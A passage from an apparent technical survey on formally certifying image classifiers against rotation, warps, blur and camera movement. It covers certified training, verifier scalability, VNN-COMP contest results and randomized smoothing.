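| Interval training and augmentation | 98.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| CGT | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

Most of the benefit on MNIST comes from training on intervals of any kind. On CIFAR-10, the shape of the intervals matters much more. A pixel ball lets every pixel vary by up to the same amount, while a rotation hardly changes the uniform areas of an image. Compared with augmentation alone, training on the ball lowered clean accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, and CGT lowered it by 3.2.

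CGT was also fast. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 6.1 seconds, compared with 5.1 for augmentation alone and 7.5 with PGD. But CGT needed about three times as much GPU memory as augmentation.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all the figures are much lower. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger WideResNet:

| Change | Seven layers: clean | Seven layers: certified | WideResNet: clean | WideResNet: certified |
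|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shearing ±2% | 27.3% | 18.7% | 35.5% | 25.7% |
| Scaling ±2% | 26.1% | 15.2% | 33.1% | 21.3% |
| Rotation ±5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | 32.2% | 17.4% |

Using Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues later certified 18% of 100 images against the same rotation on a network without geometric training. That sample is too small to distinguish the rate from either of the two rotation results in the table, but the result does show that a precise verifier can sometimes make up for the lack of special training.

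### Predicting a steering angle

Yang and colleagues also applied CGT to the steering-angle network from the previous section. Its input is a single 66 × 200 pixel colour photograph from a public Udacity dataset. It is a regression network, which returns a number instead of a label, so the verifier computes the range of angles that the network could return when the photograph rotates by up to 2 degrees either way. The training loss averages the squared errors of the lower and upper ends of that range, which pulls both ends towards the true angle.

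All three networks were trained on randomly rotated photographs, one in the ordinary way, one with dropout and one with CGT. Dropout switches off random neurons during training to keep the network from memorising its examples. The certified error measures how far the ends of the certified range lie from the true angle.

| Training | Average error | Certified error | Width of certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
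| Ordinary | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

CGT made the network more accurate than ordinary training did, which rarely happens with certified training. The dropout network's results suggest that the ordinary network had overfitted and that CGT's extra constraint also reduced overfitting. Dropout reduced it more but left the certified range useless. CGT's certified error is close to its average error plus half the width of the range, so about two thirds of the certified error comes from the network's ordinary mistakes and a third from the rotation.

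### A precise verifier on CGT networks

A network trained for intervals might suit only interval verifiers. Cohen and colleagues tested this by running Super-DeepG, which uses linear bounds, on Yang and colleagues' networks with all 10,000 test images. They chose the width of Super-DeepG's pieces so that both methods certified about the same share of images, then compared running times.

| Change | Piece width, FGV | Piece width, Super-DeepG | Certified, FGV | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time, FGV | Time, Super-DeepG |
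|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 0.25° | 2° | 94.2% | 94.3% | 0.0020 s | 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 0.0002° | 0.0125° | 63.2% | 63.1% | 1.04 s | 0.97 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing ±2% | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 18.7% | 19.4% | 0.17 s | 0.54 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling ±2% | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 15.2% | 15.9% | 0.16 s | 0.48 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 0.001° | 0.08° | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.79 s | 1.28 s |

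Linear bounds still allow pieces 8 to 80 times as wide, but intervals are fast enough to compensate. On MNIST, FGV is 85 times faster. The certified rates are equal because of how Cohen and colleagues set up the test, so they don't prove that intervals lose nothing on these networks. Super-DeepG might have certified more with narrower pieces.

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the previous section, by contrast, FGV's certified rate stayed far below Super-DeepG's even with narrower pieces. For single changes such as rotation, Super-DeepG weakens Yang and colleagues' argument for pairing special training with a crude verifier, because precise bounds are no longer slow to compute. The argument is stronger for combinations of four or five changes, on which Cohen and colleagues did not test Super-DeepG.

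### Training against blur

CGT's loss needs only an interval for each pixel over a small range of parameters. Yang and colleagues point out that it could therefore cover changes such as Gaussian blur, though they did not try this.

A filter with a known kernel P and variable strength z, as Brückner and Lomuscio define it, would be even simpler to train against than rotation. The filtered image is I + z·(I ∗ P − I), so over a piece of z's range with half-width ν, each pixel varies by at most ν·|I ∗ P − I| around its middle value. This bound is zero in uniform areas and largest at sharp edges. One could tighten the training bounds further by merging this formula with the network's first layer, which is also linear. Opposite effects of z would then cancel before the verifier computes any intervals.

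*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) addresses training against such filters. It gives motion blur from a shaking camera as an example of a change that can make vision systems fail. The failures that Brückner and Lomuscio found under strong blur all had real counterexamples, so only a different network could fix them.

### What the training costs

CGT's piece width ν sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified rate. Yang and colleagues varied it for CIFAR-10 networks under rotation of up to 2 degrees and shearing of up to 2%. Training pieces as narrow as the certification pieces gave 73.5% clean accuracy and a 45.6% certified rate, while their usual, wider setting gave 70.1% and 51.0%. The widest pieces they tried reduced clean accuracy to 66.6%, and the certified rate fell slightly to 50.8% because a network can't be certified on images it misclassifies.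 For scaling on Tiny ImageNet, moving from the narrowest to the widest pieces raised the certified rate from 9.4% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 28.5% to 25.2%.

The same trade-off persists in work on pixel noise. Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma (2026) write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that certified training sacrifices standard accuracy, while adversarial training keeps more of it but produces networks that are hard to verify. They add that interval propagation remains at the core of all recent leading methods for certified training.

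It is less clear whether training for one transformation helps with another. Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each set of changes and certified it only against those changes. Some transfer seems likely, because a network that keeps intervals narrow keeps them narrow whichever change produced them. Interval training on pixel balls let FGV certify 46.4% of the CIFAR-10 images against rotation, but the training images had also been rotated. Balunović and colleagues' DiffAI network, trained without augmentation, had errors on 51% of the shifted digits, almost as many as the standard network. Narrow intervals can't help where the network gives the wrong answer, so a network that has to withstand both rotation and blur probably needs training on both.

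## Free-form warps and camera movement

Rotation, scaling and shearing move the whole image by one rule with one or two parameters. A free-form warp, such as crumpling the paper an image is printed on, moves each part of the image differently. Turning a camera sideways also changes the image by a single rule, but it shrinks one side and enlarges the other. Free-form warps and camera movement both need new image bounds, though the network verifiers can stay much the same.

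### Letting every pixel move by itself

In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021) gave the first proofs of robustness to free-form warps. They describe a warp by a vector field, which assigns each pixel its own displacement (a, b). The new pixel at (i, j) takes its value from position (i + a, j + b) in the original image, by bilinear interpolation. In the main experiments, the only limit is that neither a nor b may exceed δ in absolute value.

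An MNIST image then has 1,568 free parameters, far too many for splitting their ranges.

The tightest interval for each pixel, on the other hand, is easy to compute. The source can lie anywhere in a square that extends δ in each direction from the pixel. Within a cell of four neighbouring pixels, the interpolated value at position (v, w) has the form

A + B·v + C·w + D·v·w

The interpolated value is linear in each of v and w when the other is fixed. From any point inside a rectangle, we can therefore move to an edge and then along it to a corner without the value ever decreasing. We can also reach a corner without the value ever increasing, so the maximum and minimum are always attained at corners. If δ is less than 1, the grid lines cut the square into four rectangles with nine distinct corners, and interpolating at those nine points gives the exact interval. If δ instead limits the Euclidean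 length of the displacement, the square becomes a disc, and finding the extremes on its boundary requires solving an equation of degree four.

For grey-scale images, the resulting box is exact. Each pixel can take any value in its interval independently of the others, so each image in the box results from some vector field. Any counterexample that a complete verifier finds is therefore a real warped image, whereas a box around rotated images always includes images that no rotation produces. In colour images, one displacement moves the red, green and blue values together, so the box includes some colours that no displacement produces.

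### Tying neighbours together

Moving each pixel independently also allows unnatural warps. If adjacent pixels move in opposite directions, the image turns jagged even when every displacement is small. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add a smoothness limit γ, which is the most that the displacements of adjacent pixels may differ in each coordinate. With γ = 0, the image can only shift as a whole.

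Intervals can't express this limit because they contain no information about displacement. The method therefore gives each pixel a lower and an upper bound that are linear in its own displacements a and b. A linear program fits these planes to the corner values. The gap between the pixel's value and a plane has the same form as the formula above, so a plane that is on the correct side at every corner is on the correct side everywhere, and the method doesn't need DeepG's search for violations.

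Linear bounds by themselves gain nothing here. Rotated pixels share one angle, whose effects can cancel, but warped pixels share no parameter. An example from the paper has two pixels, x₀ in [0, 0.25] and x₁ in [0.25, 0.75], with δ = 0.5. The proof needs x₁ to exceed x₀ by more than 0.125, and the intervals only guarantee a difference of 0. With a₀ and a₁ as the horizontal displacements, the linear bounds give

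x₁ − x₀ ≥ 0.375 + 0.5·a₁ − 0.25·a₀

This is again 0 at a₁ = −0.5 and a₀ = 0.5, but those displacements differ by a full pixel width. If γ is 0.25, the worst case is a₁ = −0.5 and a₀ = −0.25, so the difference is at least 0.1875 and the proof succeeds.

Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 images from each dataset with DeepPoly and with a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver limited to five minutes per image. They had trained the MNIST network against warps of up to half a pixel. The CIFAR-10 network had been trained with DiffAI on pixel noise.

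| Displacement δ | Smoothness γ | MNIST, DeepPoly | MNIST, MILP | CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | CIFAR-10, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No limit | 51% | 97% | 40% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78% | 98% | 45% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 92% | 98% | 53% | 71% |
| 0.4 | No limit | 6% | 89% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 40% | 91% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 77% | 99% | 37% | 69% |
| 0.5 | No limit | 0% | 76% | 20% | 32% |
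| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% | 85% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 35% | 89% | 27% | 53% |

The CIFAR-10 network is only 42.6% accurate, so a rate of 71% can't be the share of all images that are provably classified correctly. It must be the share of correctly classified images, or of all images, whose predicted label provably stays the same.

On MNIST with no smoothness limit, both verifiers start from the same exact box. The gap between 6% and 89% at δ = 0.4 therefore comes entirely from DeepPoly's approximations inside the network.

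The results for γ = 0.001 look best but are the weakest guarantees. Even opposite corners of a digit image are only 54 steps apart, so their displacements can differ by at most 0.054 pixel widths. Such warps are hardly more than shifts of the whole image, which DeepG can handle with two parameters. Setting γ = 0.1 allows real warping.

Enforcing smoothness also makes certification slower. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 108,000 neurons and δ = 0.4, a smoothness limit of 0.1 raised the MILP certification rate from 87% to 89% and the average time from 446 to 1,168 seconds per image.

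Every rotation is a vector field, but most rotations move pixels too far for this method to certify. At 5 degrees, the outermost pixels of an MNIST image move by about 1.2 pixel widths. On a digit with a black border, a certificate for δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 covers rotations of up to about 2 degrees. Ruoss and colleagues recommend DeepG or Semantify-NN for larger rotations. They also suggest feeding their intervals into DeepG to certify a warp followed by a rotation.

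### A camera looking at a flat surface

Camera movement has few parameters, like rotation, but brings in perspective. Durand and colleagues, whose faster version of PWL appeared in an earlier section, built it for this purpose and presented the work at the CVPR conference in 2026. They assume that the camera looks at something flat, such as a traffic sign or a runway. When the camera moves, the picture of a flat surface changes by a homography, a map that keeps straight lines straight but may make parallel lines converge. As a matrix, it is

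H = K · (R − t·nᵀ/d) · K⁻¹

R is the camera's rotation and t is its change of position. The vector n is perpendicular to the surface, d is the distance to the surface, and K contains the camera's focal length and image centre.

Multiplying (u, v, 1) by the inverse of H gives three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the source of the new pixel at (u, v) is at (h₁/h₃, h₂/h₃). Dividing by h₃ accounts for the effect of depth, which is that distant things look smaller. When a flat image is rotated, scaled or sheared, h₃ is always 1.

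For yaw, a turn of the camera to the left or right by an angle ψ, the source is at

u₀ = f · (f·sin ψ + u·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − u·sin ψ)

v₀ = f · v / (f·cos ψ − u·sin ψ)

Positions are measured from the image centre, and f is the focal length in pixel widths. With f = 40 and a yaw of 5 degrees, the new pixel at (10, 10) gets its value from (13.80, 10.26) in the original image, and the one at (−10, 10) from (−6.36, 9.82). The picture shifts left by more than three and a half pixels, its right side shrinks slightly, and its left side grows.

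### Where the slope limit would fail

The division by depth threatens the slope limit that DeepG and PWL rely on, because the denominator for yaw reaches zero at the critical angle

ψ_c = arctan(f/u)

For the pixel at (10, 10), the critical angle is 76 degrees. At that angle, the pixel's viewing direction is perpendicular to the camera's original line of sight, so the original picture can't contain it. As the rotation approaches the critical angle, the source position goes to infinity. Its horizontal speed is 0.74 pixel widths per degree at the start and 0.78 at 5 degrees, but about 65 at 70 degrees. The speed has no finite bound on a range that includes the critical angle.

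Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72 and 90 degrees for the pixels in their images, far outside the ranges they certify. Within those ranges, the source moves fastest at one end, so evaluating the formula for its speed there gives a valid limit. They derived such formulas for each of the three rotations and three shifts a camera can make.

The rest follows PWL, with the homography in place of the rotation formula. Durand and colleagues also changed the verifier, VENUS, to compute neuron ranges from the linear pixel bounds instead of one fixed interval per pixel, which gives it tighter ReLU bounds to start from.

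### Rates on standard networks

They then tested networks from the VNN-COMP benchmarks on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the share of images certified for the smallest MNIST network, the base CIFAR-10 network and a network for German traffic signs.

| Camera movement | Effect on a flat scene | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | Plain rotation | 61% | 69% | 0% |
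| Pitch, 0 to 5° | Perspective | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | Perspective | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | Perspective | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | Shearing | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | Vertical scaling | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Timeouts account for some of the zeros on traffic signs. Deeper networks mostly did worse. For yaw on MNIST, the rate fell from 25% with two layers to 15% with four and 7% with six.

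Durand and colleagues suggest that results were better for roll and sideways movement because these are ordinary rotation and shearing, which training often includes. How far the picture moves probably matters too. Critical angles of 72 degrees and more imply a focal length of at least 1.5 times the image width, so a yaw of 5 degrees shifts an MNIST digit by 3.5 pixels or more. In Balunović and colleagues' tests, a network with standard training failed on half the digits when they moved by up to two pixels.

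Loose bounds may explain other failures. Roll is ordinary image rotation, for which Super-DeepG certified 98% of MNIST images up to 30 degrees either way, on another network and with 1-degree pieces. Durand and colleagues name splitting as the usual remedy for wide ranges, but their reported rates are for whole ranges. The MNIST network's rate falls quickly as the yaw range widens:

| Yaw from 0 up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
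|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rates for shifts call for more caution than those for rotations. The formulas for shifts assume that the flat surface is the ground below the camera, so they treat a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse as if it were painted there. The effect of a one-metre shift also depends on the camera's height. These tests measure how networks react to a kind of distortion, but they give little evidence about how networks would react to a camera moving past a real horse.

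### The runway classifier

A runway is flat, so it suits the method better. Durand and colleagues trained a small ResNet to detect whether the runway is visible, which helps a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They used images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels to keep verification feasible. They labeled an image as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels and as showing none if it covered less than one, and they left out the images in between.

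Training included random rotations, shifts and perspective distortion, but nothing aimed at certification. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. The researchers selected images to verify from those 594, and certified 16% of the selected images against camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of 1 degree.

The figure for shifts is surprisingly low. At a height of 100 metres, climbing 10 centimetres changes the picture's scale by a thousandth, which moves each point in a 32 × 32 image by at most about 0.02 pixel widths. A classifier with 91% accuracy would be unlikely to change its answer on most images after so small a shift. Many of the missing proofs therefore probably reflect the verifier's limits, unless the test assumed a camera much closer to the ground. The paper does not separate these failures into counterexamples and timeouts.

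### Scenes with depth

The flat-scene assumption excludes parallax, the shift of near objects against far ones as the camera moves. It also excludes objects that hide parts of the surface. A pole in front of a traffic sign introduces both. If the camera only rotates, t = 0 and the term containing the surface drops out of H, so the formula holds for scenes of any shape. The rates for roll, pitch and yaw therefore don't depend on flatness.

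Certifying a classifier against camera shifts through a scene with depth requires the positions of the objects in the scene. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) takes these positions from a point cloud, a dense list of coloured points in space. A program renders each image by projecting the points onto it and keeping the nearest one at each pixel. A pixel's colour can jump when another point becomes the nearest, so it can't be bounded by limiting its slope. The method instead splits the projection into many small parts that together cover every pixel, and uses linear programming to compute linear bounds on the pixel values. The bounds are deterministic and work with ordinary network verifiers.

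The method needs a lot of data about the scene. *MetaRoom Dataset*, the collection used in the experiments, has point clouds with a density of 2.5 millimetres for 20 objects, each on a table in an otherwise empty simulated room. It also records the camera's exact position, orientation and lens parameters. The certified movements are tiny. A simplified version of the task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses ranges such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards and 0.00025 degrees of rotation, on images of 32 × 56 pixels. Hu, Liu and Zhao report that the method runs faster than randomized smoothing, an approach with probabilistic guarantees, but only for small movements.

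Newer methods replace the points with a scene model learned from photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses either a neural network that returns the colour and density at any position, or a collection of Gaussian splats, which are soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs in space. The method passes a range of camera positions through every step of rendering, using linear bounds from CROWN where it can.

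Sorting blobs by depth is one of the steps that CROWN handles poorly. Suppose a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front. Bounding the sorted list item by item allows all three to be in front at once, so the upper bound for the pixel becomes white. Ji and colleagues avoid sorting by checking whether one blob hides the other in each pair. This produces the same image for a fixed camera and gives much tighter bounds when the camera moves.

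Ji and colleagues' program handles scenes of up to a million splats, and they report that its image bounds exceed the range found by sampling by at most 3%. An earlier preprint by Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), also titled *Abstract Rendering*, bounds every pixel in a picture of a toy bulldozer while the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways. Its method was 2 to 14 times faster than a previous method for scenes made of triangles, and the older method let the camera shift but not turn. These proofs apply to pictures rendered from the learned scene, so their value for a real camera depends on how closely that scene matches the real one.

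### Several moving objects and a controller

In the methods above, the camera moves and the scene stands still. Estornell and colleagues (July 2025) keep the camera fixed and let several objects move, each by its own geometric transformation. A neural network uses the image to control the system, so a change in the image affects what the objects do next.

One of their examples is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The first link rotates by an angle θ₁ about a fixed point. The second rotates by θ₂ and also travels with the end of the first. Each link has its own image, Y₁ or Y₂, and a mask, α₁ or α₂, which is 1 where the link covers the background and 0 elsewhere. The full picture, with background Y₀, is

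Y = Y₀·(1 − α₁)·(1 − α₂) + α₁·Y₁·(1 − α₂) + α₂·Y₂

where the second link lies in front of the first. For a range of angles, say θ₁ from 45 to 50 degrees and θ₂ from 10 to 13, DeepG computes linear bounds on each moving image and each moving mask. CROWN then bounds the products in the formula. Estornell and colleagues modified it to start from DeepG's bounds, which keeps the link between pixels and angles.

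CROWN then passes the bounds on the image through the controller to get a range of possible actions. A model of the physics turns the ranges of states and actions into a range for the next state, and the calculation repeats from that range. Each time step produces a box that contains every state the system can reach at that step.

The experiments covered Acrobot, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. For each system and image size, Estornell and colleagues trained a controller with six fully connected layers by reinforcement learning. It saw only colour images of 25 × 25, 50 × 50 or 100 × 100 pixels. Bounding the picture for one time step took these times, in seconds:

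| System | 25 × 25 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.36 | 1.13 | 4.32 |
| Cart and pole | 4.83 | 5.96 | 17.28 |
| Acrobot | 4.92 | 6.03 | 26.20 |

The boxes remained useful for several time steps when compared with simulated runs from the same starting range. They widened with every step because each calculation started from the whole previous box, including states the system could not reach. For Acrobot, the boxes were visibly wider for θ₂ than for θ₁ because θ₂ usually varies more. Larger images tended to give looser boxes, but each size had its own controller, so the cause could be the image bounds or the controller's behaviour.

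The method requires a known physical model and an image that divides cleanly into separate objects. A simulator has both, because a programmer has drawn every link. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need further guarantees that the simulation matches it.

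## Where certification becomes intractable

Super-DeepG certifies a small digit classifier against rotation in under half a second per image. The same kind of proof can fail with larger networks, larger images or more parameters, and the type of failure usually indicates the cause. A complete verifier times out, an incomplete one returns "unknown", a run over many pieces never finishes, or the GPU runs out of memory.

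### Timeouts in complete verifiers

Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who built the complete solver Reluplex, proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given set of inputs is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check. But a method that could quickly decide whether one exists for every network could also be used to solve a large class of hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

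One of these hard problems is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a formula holds. Each clause lists three conditions and holds if at least one of them is met. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks that encode such formulas. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs.

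Here is one way to build such a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" fails only if x₃ is 1 and the other two are 0. ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) equals 1 for that setting and 0 for the seven others. Subtracting one such term per clause from 1 gives the first output, y₁, which reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the second output checks for this:

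y₂ = Σ (ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(2x_i − 1))

Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 therefore satisfies the formula, so a verifier that can always find such an input or prove that none exists can solve 3-SAT.

The theorem is about the worst case. In the 2026 contest, four verifiers solved all 100 of these test networks, which had up to 100 variables.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to rotation. The 3-SAT network has a free input for every variable, while a rotation has only one input, the angle. With one input, a single layer of n ReLUs divides the angle range into at most n + 1 pieces, which are easy to search. The image bounds make the problem hard again because they allow each pixel to lie anywhere between its lower and upper line, so the verifier must handle 784 free values for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

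Durand and colleagues had this problem when certifying against camera movement. Their complete verifier, VENUS, never timed out on MNIST and timed out twice on CIFAR-10, but timed out 178 times on traffic signs, where it certified nothing. Average verification time was 8 seconds for MNIST, 41 for CIFAR-10 and 5,324 for traffic signs. Computing the image bounds took less time for traffic signs than for CIFAR-10, so the bottleneck was verifying the network.

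Six movements and 100 images make up to 600 queries, so timeouts don't explain all the missing traffic-sign proofs. The networks also seem fragile. Durand and colleagues took them from the contest's benchmarks, and in 2026 the winning verifier, αβ-CROWN, found counterexamples to robustness against plain pixel noise in 36 of 45 traffic-sign queries and proved robustness in none.

Even networks trained for certification cause timeouts. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six such networks against pixel noise, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. αβ-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, which adds up to 35 days of computing without an answer. For two CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in width, the results were:

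| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible certified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified images. The wide network has the lower certified rate, but it could still be more robust.

### Proofs that end in "unknown"

An incomplete verifier avoids timeouts by stopping early, which leaves some queries undecided. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) compares an exact and an approximate version of the same analysis on 20 queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The exact version proved eight, found three counterexamples and timed out on nine after 15 minutes each. The approximate version proved ten, found three counterexamples and left seven unknown, taking 0.7 seconds on average.

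Choosing better lines for each ReLU can reduce the number of unknowns, but only up to a point. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues studied the best result possible for any method that bounds each ReLU separately, and found that a considerable gap to the exact answer remained.

The small DeepPoly example from the first section has this problem. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and it adds r = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum of r + q is 2, but DeepPoly's bound is 3. The tightest convex region around a single ReLU is the triangle between its upper line and its two lower lines. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs have the input 1, and both triangles allow the output 1.5, so the sum can reach 3 even though the input square is exact. A verifier that uses these triangles therefore cannot prove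 that r + q stays below 2.5, however precise its image bounds are.

There are two ways past this limit. One is to consider ReLUs together, for example by adding the constraint r + q ≤ 2. αβ-CROWN derives extra constraints, called cutting planes, to do this. The other is to split the problem. Splitting both ReLUs into their linear cases gives a bound of exactly 2. Halving the range of x₂ lowers the bound only to 2.67, and splitting the range further brings it closer to 2.

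The contest results show how much these techniques matter. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for a counterexample and then tries CROWN, first with standard lines and then with lines optimised for the query, but never splits anything. On 400 pixel-noise queries for residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, SuperSimple proved none, while αβ-CROWN proved 266. SuperSimple was at a disadvantage because the benchmark designers had already removed the images that plain CROWN can certify, but optimising the lines did not prove any of the remaining queries.

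### More parameters

Splitting the parameter range overcomes the limit when there are one or two parameters. But each added parameter multiplies both the number of pieces and the number of grid cells Super-DeepG uses inside each piece. If it splits every range into 10 pieces and every piece into 100 cells per parameter, it computes each pixel 1,000 times for one parameter and 10¹⁵ times for five. At a billion computations per second, the five-parameter case would take more than 11 days per pixel.

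Certification can become intractable because it needs too many proofs, even if each one is quick and successful. Camera movement has six parameters, but Durand and colleagues reported results for only one at a time. DeepG's adaptive search skips many grid cells. This delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because the pieces still multiply.

### Larger images and networks

In Balunović and colleagues' 2019 tests on large residual networks, verifying the network took much longer than computing the image bounds. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 2 degrees either way, DeepG computed the bounds in 25 seconds on average. The network verifier then took 528 seconds per image on ResNet-Tiny and 1,652 on ResNet-18, so computing the bounds faster would have reduced the total time by less than 5%.

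By 2026, Cohen and colleagues could use Super-DeepG to certify Tiny ImageNet images against rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction. They split this range into 500 pieces of 0.02 degrees, and each image took 3.73 seconds. Their classifier was a residual network from the contest, with 3.6 million parameters and 9,408 input values (56 × 56 colour pixels). Super-DeepG certified 18 of the first 100 test images, or 31% of the 59 that the network classified correctly before rotation.

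It did better on 2% scaling (36 images) and 2% shearing (48), probably partly because these changes move the pixels less. A 5-degree rotation moves the corner of a 56 × 56 image about 3.4 pixel widths, while 2% scaling moves it about 0.8. Cohen and colleagues don't report how many of the 41 uncertified images the network misclassifies at some angle, so the share of failures due to loose bounds is unknown.

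FGV ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte GPU when this rotation was split into 100,000 pieces, each 0.0001 degrees wide. Processing the pieces in smaller groups might have avoided the crash, but the certified rate would probably have levelled off eventually, as it did on CIFAR-10.

By a rough calculation, Super-DeepG could need about an hour per image on ImageNet. ImageNet classifiers usually take 224 × 224 pixels, 16 times as many as in the images that Super-DeepG now handles in 3.73 seconds each. If the network also has 16 times as many neurons, full back-substitution can take up to 256 times as long, because each neuron needs its own pass through earlier layers that have also grown. Each degree of rotation also moves the corners four times as many pixel widths, so the rotation range would probably have to be split into pieces four times narrower. An hour per image is slow but possible for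 a test set of a hundred images. Precision may be the greater obstacle, since ImageNet networks are usually deeper and their bounds loosen with every layer.

### The largest networks in the 2026 contest

Verifiers have handled much larger networks for other image changes. The table gives αβ-CROWN's results in the 2026 contest.

| Network | Image size | Image change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
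|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 for ImageNet | 224 × 224 | Pixel noise on one pixel up to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network for Tiny ImageNet | 56 × 56 | Pixel noise | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers | 32 × 32 | Pixel noise | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 | Pixel noise | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Convolutional networks for MetaRoom | 32 × 56 | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
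| MNIST classifier with an image generator | 28 × 28 | Learned shearing | 64 | 8 | 0 |

Neither a large image nor a large network rules out a proof by itself, even for a network the size of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. Whether a proof is feasible also depends on how many pixels change and by how much. Changing a single pixel leaves most ReLUs with a fixed sign, but a rotation can change nearly every pixel in a photograph.

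The transformers and the detector are much smaller than the models people normally use. The transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the noise changes each pixel by at most 1/255. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose false proofs, because they removed most images with known counterexamples. To make the detector, they replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. The property checked for the detector requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the object.

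None of the image benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe computes rotated or blurred images from a formula. The two closest are MetaRoom and the learned shearing benchmark, in which a neural network generates the sheared digits. These results therefore show how far network verifiers can scale, but not whether a vision transformer or an object detector can be certified against rotation.

### Randomized smoothing

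Other researchers had certified ImageNet classifiers against much larger rotations years earlier, with a probabilistic guarantee. In 2020, Marc Fischer, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev published a certification method for transformations such as rotation. In 2021, Linyi Li, Maurice Weber and colleagues reached a certified rate of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. Both groups used randomized smoothing, which makes many randomly changed copies of an image, runs the original network on each, and returns the most frequent label.

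In the simplest version, the random change is a rotation by an angle drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Rotating the image by 5 degrees beforehand merely shifts this distribution by 5 degrees, so the vote changes slowly. If the correct label gets a share of at least p of all possible votes, where p is above one half, it keeps its majority for every rotation up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

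where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 20 degrees and p = 0.933, R is 30 degrees.

This formula assumes that two rotations in a row are the same as one larger rotation. On a pixel grid they differ slightly, because each interpolation blurs the image. Practical methods therefore have to bound the interpolation error, and they add random pixel noise to make the vote robust to it.

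The guarantee covers every angle up to R, including angles that nobody sampled. It is probabilistic because the method has to estimate p from a limited number of votes. If all n votes go to the correct label, then with confidence 1 − α

p ≥ α^(1/n)

For 99.9% confidence (α = 0.001) and 100 unanimous votes, this gives p ≥ 0.933, just enough for the 30 degrees in the example. If some votes are wrong, the method needs more votes in total.

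Smoothing scales well because it only runs the network and needs no bounds for individual layers, so it works with any architecture. However, the guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original network, so a deployed system must vote on every image. With 100 votes per image, a system processing 30 images per second would need 3,000 network runs per second, compared with 30 for a network with a deterministic certificate.

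### Whether a probabilistic guarantee is enough

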